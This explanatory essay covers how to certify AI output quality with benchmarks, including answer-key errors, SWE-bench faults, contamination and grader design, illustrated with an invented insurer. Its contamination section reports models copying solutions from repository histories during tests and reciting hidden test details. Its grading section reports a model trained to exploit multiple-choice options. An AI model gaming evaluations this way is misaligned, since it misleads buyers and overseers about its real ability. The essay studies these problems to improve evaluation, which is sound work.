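# Certifying the quality of AI outputs with ground-truth benchmarks, and what changes when a task has no right answer

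## What a quality certificate says and who relies on it

A quality certificate for an AI system is a statement that the average quality of the system's outputs on one kind of task is at least a certain level, with a stated chance that the statement is wrong. It can be a clause in a contract or a page in a technical report. The evidence usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. Benchmarks work well for tasks that have right answers, but much of the work that people now buy from AI has no right answer.

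Suppose a health insurer wants to buy AI for two jobs. The insurer and its figures are invented. One system will read medical records and assign a diagnosis code to each. The other will write letters explaining to customers why the insurer refused their claims. Each system comes from a provider, a company that runs an AI model and sells its outputs. What could each provider prove about the quality of its outputs before the insurer signs a contract?

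The provider of the coding system can show how often the system picks the right code. The insurer picks a thousand old records, its senior coders decide the right code for each one, the system codes the same records, and somebody counts the matches. The provider of the letters can offer samples, a customer survey or the opinion of a panel of claims staff as evidence, but it can't count right answers because no single letter is the right one.

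### Ground truth and average quality

The letters have no ground truth, meaning a right answer established independently of the system under test. If the senior coders had seen the system's suggestion before making up their minds, their agreement with it would be much weaker evidence that it was correct. An answer key is the stored set of right answers, or of checks such as software tests, that a benchmark grades against. A grader is whatever turns an output into a score, whether a matching rule, a software test, a person or another AI model. Coding is a verifiable task, since a grader can check the output against an answer key or by running a test. Letter writing is an open-ended task, since many outputs are acceptable and no answer key determines which are good.

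In both cases the buyer wants to know the average output quality, the expected score of the system's output on a task drawn at random from a stated kind of task. In symbols,

q = E[s(x, f(x))]

where x is the randomly drawn task, f(x) is the system's output, s is the score that the grader gives it, and E stands for the average over all such draws. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is simply the accuracy.

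*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of the market for AI outputs, uses one symbol for quality, which means average accuracy where a task has verifiable ground truth and average user satisfaction where the task is open-ended. This is convenient in a market model, but the two are different sorts of evidence, since a customer can be quite satisfied with a letter that misstates the policy. For open-ended questions, the paper's experiments scored an answer by its similarity to a true reference answer minus its similarity to a false one, which measures neither accuracy nor satisfaction.

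### The five parts of a certificate

Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so certification relies on a sample. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing and testing certificates based on samples, and describes the procedure behind them. The tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, counts the k outputs that meet the rule for success, and uses N and k to calculate a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability, often 95%. For example, the paper certifies with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

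For a buyer, a usable certificate has five parts: the population of tasks, the exact system and its settings, the scoring rule, the level claimed, and the chance of error. A complete one for the insurer's coding task might read as follows (all figures invented):

> **Population:** records of adult outpatient visits that the insurer received in 2025.  
> **System:** System A, version 3.1, at medium reasoning effort, with one attempt per record and no human correction.  
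> **Scoring rule:** an output is right only if the full code matches the one that two senior coders agreed on without seeing the system's output.  
> **Level:** the system assigns the right main diagnosis code to at least 93% of the population. (The tester drew 1,000 records at random, and the system coded 945 correctly.)  
> **Chance of error:** at most 5%.

The 93% is meaningless if any of these lines is missing. Without the population, a sales team could quote the figure to a hospital whose records describe complicated surgery. Without the scoring rule, nobody could tell whether the system had to find the full code or only the broad category of disease, which is much easier.

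The line about settings is easy to overlook, but a model's accuracy can depend on its test-time compute. This is the computation the model spends on producing an answer, for example by reasoning longer or drawing several attempts, and a provider can turn it up or down for different tasks. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical providers whose models diagnose patients from medical records. The first model reaches 70% accuracy at low compute and 90% at high compute; the second reaches 50% and 95%, and costs twenty times as much to run at high compute. A buyer who sees "95%" in the second provider's brochure but receives the low-compute mode gets about half the advertised accuracy.

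The system got 94.5% of the sample right, but the tester certifies only 93%, with a 5% chance of error, because a thousand records drawn at random may happen to be slightly easier than the rest. A smaller test would need a larger margin. With 95 right out of 100, the tester could certify only about 90% at the same chance of error. The 5% means that if testers repeated the procedure many times with fresh records, at most one certificate in twenty would state a level above the system's true one.

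### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

"945 out of 1,000" can be read as a fact about those thousand records or as an estimate for all records like them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed a statistical model that separates the two. NIST's *New Report* (2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions included in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider set of similar questions.

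The insurer already knows the right codes for its thousand test records and is paying to have the next hundred thousand coded. A buyer therefore nearly always wants generalized accuracy, which is why the certificate above describes a population rather than a test. An exception would be a one-off backlog that the test covers in full. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of questions is partly chance. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a lead on a leaderboard may not hold with a different draw of questions.

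Moving from the first reading to the second requires some justification. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) accepts a benchmark score as an estimate of expected error only under certain conditions, including limits on how far the test data and the models depend on one another. Even then, the estimate covers only more questions of the same sort. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, separates this modest inference from the more ambitious one people usually have in mind when they cite a score, which extends to other formats and real working conditions. Its example is a model that scores 95% on medical questions from textbooks and is then given the noisier, more ambiguous questions of a clinic, which are a new domain for it.

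### Who uses the figures

Buyers use quality figures to choose between providers and to decide whether to buy at all. A platform that routes tasks needs these figures for every job it assigns. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose such a platform. The buyer submits a small set of representative queries, each provider estimates its own quality on them and names a price, and the platform gives the work to the provider offering the most quality net of price. This is still a proposal, and it relies on the platform being able to check the quality that providers report, especially since payment depends on those reports.

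Regulators can act when an accuracy figure looks false. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, which is barely better than chance if half the texts are human-written. The agency alleged that the product's model had learned to classify only academic writing. The advertisement gave the 98% figure without limiting it to that kind of text, for which it might have held. The FTC's final order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence.

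Providers use the figures to sell, and they have mostly produced the figures themselves. Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?*, written when GPT-4o was OpenAI's best model, complained that companies were grading and reporting their own performance with no outside examiner. That has begun to change. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Developers can submit models but cannot see the test sets. This guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Researchers and domain experts may also contribute their own datasets and tasks, and NIST will test leading models on them in return, which may interest buyers with unusual data (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches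 AI Model Evaluation Program*). Some providers also want outsiders to be able to trust their numbers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for benchmarks of proprietary models.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". A buyer comparing two published percentages therefore cannot assume that both were produced under the same rules.

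### Why reading the outputs is not enough

Reading a handful of outputs instead of using statistics is a weak test of a system. A system that miscodes one record in twenty will still code twenty records in a row without an error about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

The reader may also fail to recognize an error. Economists call services credence goods when the seller knows much more than the buyer about what the buyer needs or has received. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulates such markets with AI agents as both experts and consumers, gives medical, legal and financial services as examples. A seller can charge for more than it provided, or provide too little, and the customer may never find out.

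Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how well people judge answers they cannot check. They showed high school graduates eight hard problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, by design, and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 25 people in each group.

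Explanations made participants' verdicts slightly more accurate, but some also made participants more likely to accept answers in general. When participants read an argument in favor of the answer, the share of answers they accepted rose from 57.3% to 66.0%, but only 58.3% of their verdicts were right. Accuracy was highest, at 60.4%, in two groups. One had read the model's full reasoning, which made people more willing to call any answer correct. The other had read arguments both for and against the answer, and its verdicts were better balanced. The study is small, and it tested a system that was wrong half the time, which no sensible insurer would buy. Still, the results suggest that a fluent justification is poor evidence of quality for a reader who could not have done the work.

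The insurer is better placed than those participants to judge diagnosis codes, because it employs people who can redo the task. If they redid every record, there would be no point in buying the system, so it makes more sense for them to check a random sample carefully and use a certificate to extend the result to the rest.

### Degrees of verifiability

The line between verifiable and open-ended tasks is blurry. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines verifiability as the expected agreement between a human verifier's judgment and the ground-truth judgment. On that definition, verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on both the task and the person checking it.

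Arithmetic is at one end of the range of tasks, where questions have a right answer. The product of 17 and 23 is 391, and anyone who checks an answer with a calculator will reach the same verdict.

Computer code can be checked by running tests, but the tests cover only what their author thought of. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) reports that many tests are so closely tied to the author's own solution that they reject other correct ones, for instance by checking for a software library that the task never required. Tests can also contain hidden assumptions, such as that a person is shorter than three meters. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* observes that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool. The tool then writes both the code and the tests, so the tests are no longer independent evidence that the code works.

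A factual report is even harder to certify. Suppose the insurer asks for ten pages on why claims for back surgery have risen. A careful reader can trace each number to its source, but checking the facts won't show whether the report left out the main cause. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, says that the factual accuracy of AI-written documentation often looks acceptable on inspection but takes a lot of work to audit properly. It argues that the strengths of current coding systems depend more on whether the work can be verified than on how difficult it is. Since benchmarks mostly measure the verifiable part of the work, their scores overstate how well the systems do the rest.

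The refusal letter is at the far end of the range, but a clerk can still check parts of it: the claim number, the policy clause and the appeal deadline. Those checks don't show whether the customer understands the decision and knows what to do next. The computer scientist Lydia Chilton made a similar point to Communications of the ACM about sales emails. An AI system can write one that looks and sounds right, but it may not get the response the sender wanted.

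Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gradation in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected real verdicts on 2.8 million texts, such as which code changes a project accepted, which papers won prizes and which stories readers voted for, and arranged them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. They compared three ways of predicting the verdicts. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added written criteria, which an AI model applied. The third learned directly from the texts and verdicts. In every field, including mathematics and software, written criteria captured something that the programs missed, and there was something further that only direct learning captured. They estimate that people can put into words at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, law and journalism, compared with 61% to 85%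 in humor, creative writing and peer review.

These figures measure what people chose rather than what was correct. A maintainer may reject working code because it is ugly, so the gaps in mathematics and software do not undermine answer keys as tests of correctness, but they do mean that a perfect score against a key may not cover everything a buyer cares about. The 42 tasks did not include letters to policyholders, so the study does not show how much of what makes a letter good the insurer could write down as criteria.

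## Choosing the tasks and checking the answer key

The calculation behind a certificate assumes that the questions represent the work and that the answer key is right. Getting both takes much more labor than the calculation. For a buyer with records of past work, like the invented insurer, the job runs in this order:

1. Define the population of tasks, including its dates and exclusions.
2. Draw a random sample from it, preferably from work that people have really had to do.
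3. Write the answer key without looking at the system's output.
4. Get other qualified people to check the key independently.
5. Keep the questions and the key secret.
6. Replace the questions when they wear out. That happens when they leak, when the work changes, or when systems score so well that most of their remaining "errors" are mistakes in the key.

Using records that are already at hand can easily bias the sample. Suppose the insurer's training department has 400 records with agreed codes (all figures for the insurer are invented). Using them would save weeks, but somebody chose them because they illustrate the rules clearly, and ordinary records are messier. A random draw from all the outpatient records of 2025 avoids this problem but may contain too few records of a rare kind. If psychiatric visits make up 4% of those records, a draw of 1,000 will include only about 40. The tester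 can draw 300 psychiatric records separately and give them a combined weight of 4% in the overall average, a method called stratified sampling.

Past work supplies realistic questions but not necessarily right answers. Clerks working at speed entered the codes in the insurer's database, and a system that reproduced those codes perfectly would also reproduce the clerks' mistakes. Two senior coders therefore recode every sampled record without seeing the old code or each other's choice, then discuss the records on which they differ. The certificate should state the number of any records they still can't agree on, because dropping hard records makes the test set easier than the population the certificate describes. The tester also has to delete the old code from each record before the system reads it, so that the system can't copy it.

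### Whether the test measures the work

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim people base on it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of published language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small AI model screened out irrelevant papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts then picked 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same 21 questions about each.

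| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Questions chosen partly because they were easy to get | at least 27.0% |
| At least some questions drawn at random | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

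Nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". For certification, the figures on random sampling and statistics are the most worrying, because the usual calculation of a certificate's chance of error assumes that the tester drew the questions at random from a known population. Most of these benchmarks would need further work before they could support a certificate, although many of their creators only wanted to compare models.

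Borrowed questions may have been selected in ways that aren't obvious. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. The insurer's training records have the same defect.

The percentages are approximate, because reviewers didn't always agree. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some of the ones buyers see most often.

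Several of the review's eight recommendations apply directly to a certificate. One is to measure only the intended ability. If System A picks the right code but omits the decimal point, a strict matching rule marks it wrong, and the score partly measures punctuation. Another is to study the errors. If most of them are on blurred scans, those scans belong in the test only if the system will receive similar ones at work. Otherwise, the test understates its accuracy. The review also recommends keeping some questions private and reporting the sample size and uncertainty. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, but they want its creators to explain each item they skip. A buyer could reasonably ask a provider for the same explanations.

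### When the key is wrong

Suppose that 5% of the answers in the insurer's key are wrong, and that the coding system is right 98% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the system matches the key on about 93% of records:

0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

The system loses credit whenever it gives the right code and the key has the wrong one. It can also gain credit by making the same mistake as the key, but if its mistakes are unrelated to the key's, this adds at most 0.02 × 0.05, or a tenth of a percentage point. A larger sample, even a hundred thousand records, would make the tester more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it.

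The system's mistakes and the key's may well be related, since a record that misleads a senior coder may mislead the system too. If the system's 2% of errors all fall among the 5% of records where the key is wrong, and it gives the same wrong codes, it scores 97%. In the extreme case, a system trained on old records checked by the same coders could learn their habits so well that it scores 100% while being right 95% of the time. A contract that demanded a score of 95% would accept that system and could reject one that is right 98% of the time but doesn't share the key's mistakes.

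A 5% error rate is realistic. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked fifteen popular benchmarks on which models already scored so highly that many researchers had stopped using them. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong stored answers and removed faulty questions, such as an arithmetic problem that mentioned ten cattle stalls and then twenty, and a question about a curve that didn't give its equations. They called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

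In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found 27 faulty questions or answers in a sample of 300, or 9%, although their introduction says 5%. In some reading comprehension tests the share reached about 30%, largely because the questions had more acceptable answers than the key listed. For eight of the fourteen benchmarks where they could make the comparison, faults in the benchmark caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. On SVAMP, another arithmetic set, the average model made 18.8 errors before the cleaning and 4.3 after it. On GSM8K the average fell only from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of those errors were real.

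All 24 models in the study, which were current in January 2025, still made mistakes on the cleaned questions. Their average error rates across five categories of text questions ranged from 0.75% to 11.09%. Some errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded the result of a division up by one when it was already a whole number. Noise in the original answer keys had helped hide such faults, because a developer whose model scored 95% could assume that the other 5% were bad questions.

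Vendrow and colleagues point out that this method of cleaning misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key. This can bias a certificate in the system's favor, because if the insurer's staff recheck only the records that System A got "wrong", corrections can raise its score but not lower it. They also need to recheck a random sample of the records it got "right", where the system and the key may share a mistake. The checkers will make some mistakes too. When Vendrow and colleagues checked 100 questions that another team of experts had already re-examined, they disagreed with that team once, over a correct answer that an expert had changed to a wrong one.

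If a full recheck costs too much, the insurer could have two new coders redo 200 records drawn at random from the test. It could then estimate the key's error rate and print it beside the score.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark from 2023, shows how an answer key can pass a careful check and still fail. Its problems come from twelve open-source Python projects, and each is a bug report or request that a programmer once resolved. The AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Those tests are the answer key, and they include tests submitted with the programmer's own solution.

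The original SWE-bench contained vague reports and unfair tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems. Three engineers judged each problem independently, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure, and scores on it became a standard figure in model launches.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, which they considered fairly low. They were more concerned about the choice of problems. Nearly half came from Django, a Python tool for building websites, and an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the problems within an hour. The problems were also public, and half dated from 2020 or earlier, so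 models had probably seen the code in training. A high score was good evidence of skill at small repairs to familiar Python projects, but weaker evidence of skill at working on a company's private code.

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, even if every problem outside the audit is sound.

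In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a programmer who chose any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults. Three engineers had approved each of these problems in 2024, perhaps because it is hard to foresee every correct solution that a test will reject. Looking at failed attempts makes such faults easier to find.

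If 16% of the problems are nearly impossible to solve without having seen the answers, a score above 84% may be a sign of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it at about that version. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark over up to fifteen turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text word for word.

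OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Denain's analysis, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though the page still gives the old 5–10% estimate of the error rate.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported another audit, in which AI agents with human review found 200 broken tasks and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent auditor examined the whole set in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This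 estimate is lower partly because OpenAI's also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient.

Lenient tests instead make the score too high, because they let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro named this as the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks. Even a solution that does what the tests require may not be good enough for the people who maintain the software. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. These benchmarks can therefore understate accuracy on some tasks and overstate it on others, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct the score.

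### Contamination and its size

Some contamination happens during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch AI guards against this in its own tests by deleting the later history and cutting off network access.

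Exposure in training is harder to establish, because outsiders rarely see the training data. Testers have looked for questions to which a model assigns suspiciously high probability. They have also shown a model half a question to see whether it could complete it, and compared its scores on old questions and newly written ones of the same type. Each of these signs can have other explanations. A model may complete a question correctly because the first half makes the second obvious, and the new questions may be harder.

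*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a more direct method on base models, which have been trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants. The testers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble". The testers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer, and neither had been in the input.

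They tried this on four models and twenty benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and 80% of those in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of the HumanEval problems and under 1% of the GSM8K ones. They then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points, while ERNIE's fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last.

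The adjusted score is a useful warning but a poor estimate of ability. It gives the model no credit for leaked questions that it could have solved unaided, and it misses questions that the model learned from but never recited. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure with 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the question. For each of two models and two kinds of task, Singh trained two versions, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Every task could then be given to a version that had seen its answer and to one that hadn't.

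The unexposed versions scored about 25%, as guessing would. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Rewording the questions hardly reduced the gain, so a tester can't make a leaked question new just by paraphrasing it. Changing the questions' structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. A buyer can't correct a provider's score by subtracting these figures, because the effect varied so much even within one experiment, and because a capable model would answer many real test questions correctly without having seen them.

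For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the evidence is less direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also compares scores on 89 programming tasks before and after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be due to harder tasks, but another result is harder to explain without a leak. One task is to write a piece of four-part harmony, and its instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the testers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check.

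The insurer's records have never been on the web, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. The insurer should still ask whether the provider has handled any of them before, for example in a trial the previous year. It is fine for a system to have learned the official coding manual, because it needs that knowledge for the job, just as a human coder does.

### Secret tests, new tests and outside testers

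The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret, but this gets harder once the test is used. If System A runs on the provider's computers, the insurer has to send it the thousand records, and the provider could keep them. The insurer keeps the answer key, but the provider's own coders could write another. A contract can forbid this, and secure environments like those that Isaac and colleagues are piloting may eventually make it technically difficult. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for instance through training on another model's outputs.

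New questions are safer than old ones that have been kept secret, so LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding recent problems. But somebody has to write a new answer key every time. If two senior coders each spend ten minutes on a record, a thousand records take about 333 hours of their combined time, before they discuss any disagreements. Scores from different years also become harder to compare, since a drop may mean that the system got worse or that the new records are more difficult. The tester can separate the two by running the old and new versions of the system on the same new records. Unlike most benchmark creators, an insurer at least gets new questions every day.

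A buyer without the staff to do this may prefer an outside tester, such as NIST with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, which most of the 445 benchmarks in the review lack.

In its July 24 road map for the program, NIST (2026) described three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and results from a single model. AITE was then in the first of four phases, in which NIST accepts only a few more tests and models while it works out its procedures. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests, but the road map sets no dates for the later phases, which depend on capacity and on how many organizations take part. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a page of answers for participants, NIST tells readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. A good score on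 genomics would therefore be little evidence of how well a model would do the insurer's coding task, and the insurer would have to get NIST to accept that task as a test.

Secret tests also have a drawback for everybody who relies on them, because outsiders can't inspect the questions. People found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro by reading the tasks, running the tests and disputing the verdicts. If those tests had been secret, the one that required a function called "get_annotation" would have kept failing good solutions, and developers with disappointing scores couldn't have found out why. A neutral tester has less reason than a provider to skew the results, but it can write a faulty answer key just as easily.

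A tester can share some information about a benchmark without revealing its questions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on the questions left after cleaning. A tester could publish most of this before retiring the questions, and the questions themselves afterward. The insurer can do something similar on a small scale. After the test, it shows the provider the records that System A got wrong and lets the provider contest the answer key. Coders who don't know which answer is whose then settle each dispute. Because the provider has now seen those records, the next certificate needs a new draw of records.

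## Grading answers against the key

A grader can pass a wrong output (a false acceptance), which raises the measured accuracy, or fail a right one (a false rejection), which lowers it. Faulty answer keys cause both errors, but graders also make them when the key is perfect, and how often depends on the method used to compare the output with the key.

### Matching words and numbers

The simplest grader is exact match, which passes an output only if it has the same characters as the stored answer. It suits the insurer's diagnosis codes because each code has one standard spelling and a program can remove stray spaces before comparing them.

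Exact match works badly for answers in words. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested graders on short factual questions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. In their pilot study, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Many of the rejected answers were paraphrases or missing from the list of accepted answers. A looser rule, which accepts any output that contains a listed answer, cut the false rejections to 19 but accepted two of the wrong answers.

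They then graded 998 answers from five older systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing. People looked up the facts for 400 of these answers and judged 384 right or wrong. Some graders give partial credit, so the table shows average credit.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit denied to right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Listed answer appears anywhere in the output | 5.8% | 28.4% |
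| BEM, a model trained to recognize equivalent answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Large language model comparing with the list, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm, which can also consult outside evidence | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact match did even worse here than in the pilot, probably because chatbots tend to reply in full sentences.

Grading numerical answers requires a rule for equivalence, since 1/2, 0.5 and 50% can all be the same answer. If the key has 0.333, a strict comparison marks 1/3 wrong. A tolerance of 5% accepts $1,040 when the right total is $1,000. Programs such as MATH-Verify use algebraic rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) considered MATH-Verify reliable enough to treat its verdicts as ground truth, so their study can't show how often it errs. Any numerical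 grader will also pass a right number that the system reached by a wrong method.

### Multiple choice and free answers

Multiple choice avoids the matching problem, because the grader only has to compare letters, but it makes the task easier. If a system knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from m options, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/m

With four options per question, a system that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 85% on average. If a provider tested System A by offering it four codes per record, the test would also be much easier than the real job, which is to find the right code among tens of thousands.

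The options can also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. On MMMU-Pro, a test about images, it reached 51% without seeing the image or the question. MMLU-Pro is a version of an older test, MMLU, with extra wrong options written by a language model to make it harder. Relative to guessing, Qwen3-4B did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

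These figures show how much information the options leak to a model trained to exploit it, not that ordinary models use it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But options also help models catch wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually worked out their own answer first and, if it wasn't on the list, tried again or went through the options one by one. At the insurer, System A will have no such sign that its first code was wrong.

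To measure the effect, the researchers gave another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same hard mathematics problems with and without options. Its multiple-choice results poorly predicted whether it could produce the answer unaided, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without the options. Asking it about each option separately raised the agreement only to 0.43.

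On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models when the multiple-choice options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. Rankings also changed, so multiple-choice scores could mislead even a buyer who only wants to know which of two models is better. The comparison covers only questions that have a single, specific answer without the options, which left 126 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro and shifted the mix toward science and engineering. Many of the other questions made no sense without their options, so a tester can't convert an old multiple-choice test just by deleting the options.

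### Letting a model compare the answers

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the system answers freely and a second model decides whether its answer means the same as the stored one. This is usually easier than judging correctness without a reference answer. They graded 800 responses by hand and found that recent models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

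This seems to conflict with the table above, where a large model denied right answers 19.8% of their credit. The results probably differ because the two studies used different standards. Chandak and colleagues used questions with only one right answer and had people compare each response with the answer in the key, while Feng and colleagues had people check the facts. A model can therefore be excellent at matching responses to the key and still reject many right answers that the key doesn't list.

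Feng and colleagues designed FactForm to reduce these rejections. It passes an answer that matches the list, unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. Otherwise, it checks the answer against a note drawn from Wikipedia. It searches for that evidence using only the question, so the answer can't influence what it finds. FactForm withheld less than half as much credit from right answers as the yes-or-no model did, but it gave more credit to wrong ones.

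Which grader is better for a certificate depends on the system being certified. If those error rates carried over to a system that is right 90% of the time, the yes-or-no model would mark about 72% of its answers correct and FactForm about 83%. For a system that is right only 10% of the time, the figures would be about 10% and 16%. False rejections cause most of the error when the system is good, so the certificate understates its accuracy, but when the system is bad, false acceptances can make the certificate false by overstating it.

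Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a system could get past the matching model by giving vague answers or several at once. A scoring rule should specify how to grade an output that names two codes, one of them right. If the insurer needs a single code, that output is wrong.

### Formal proofs

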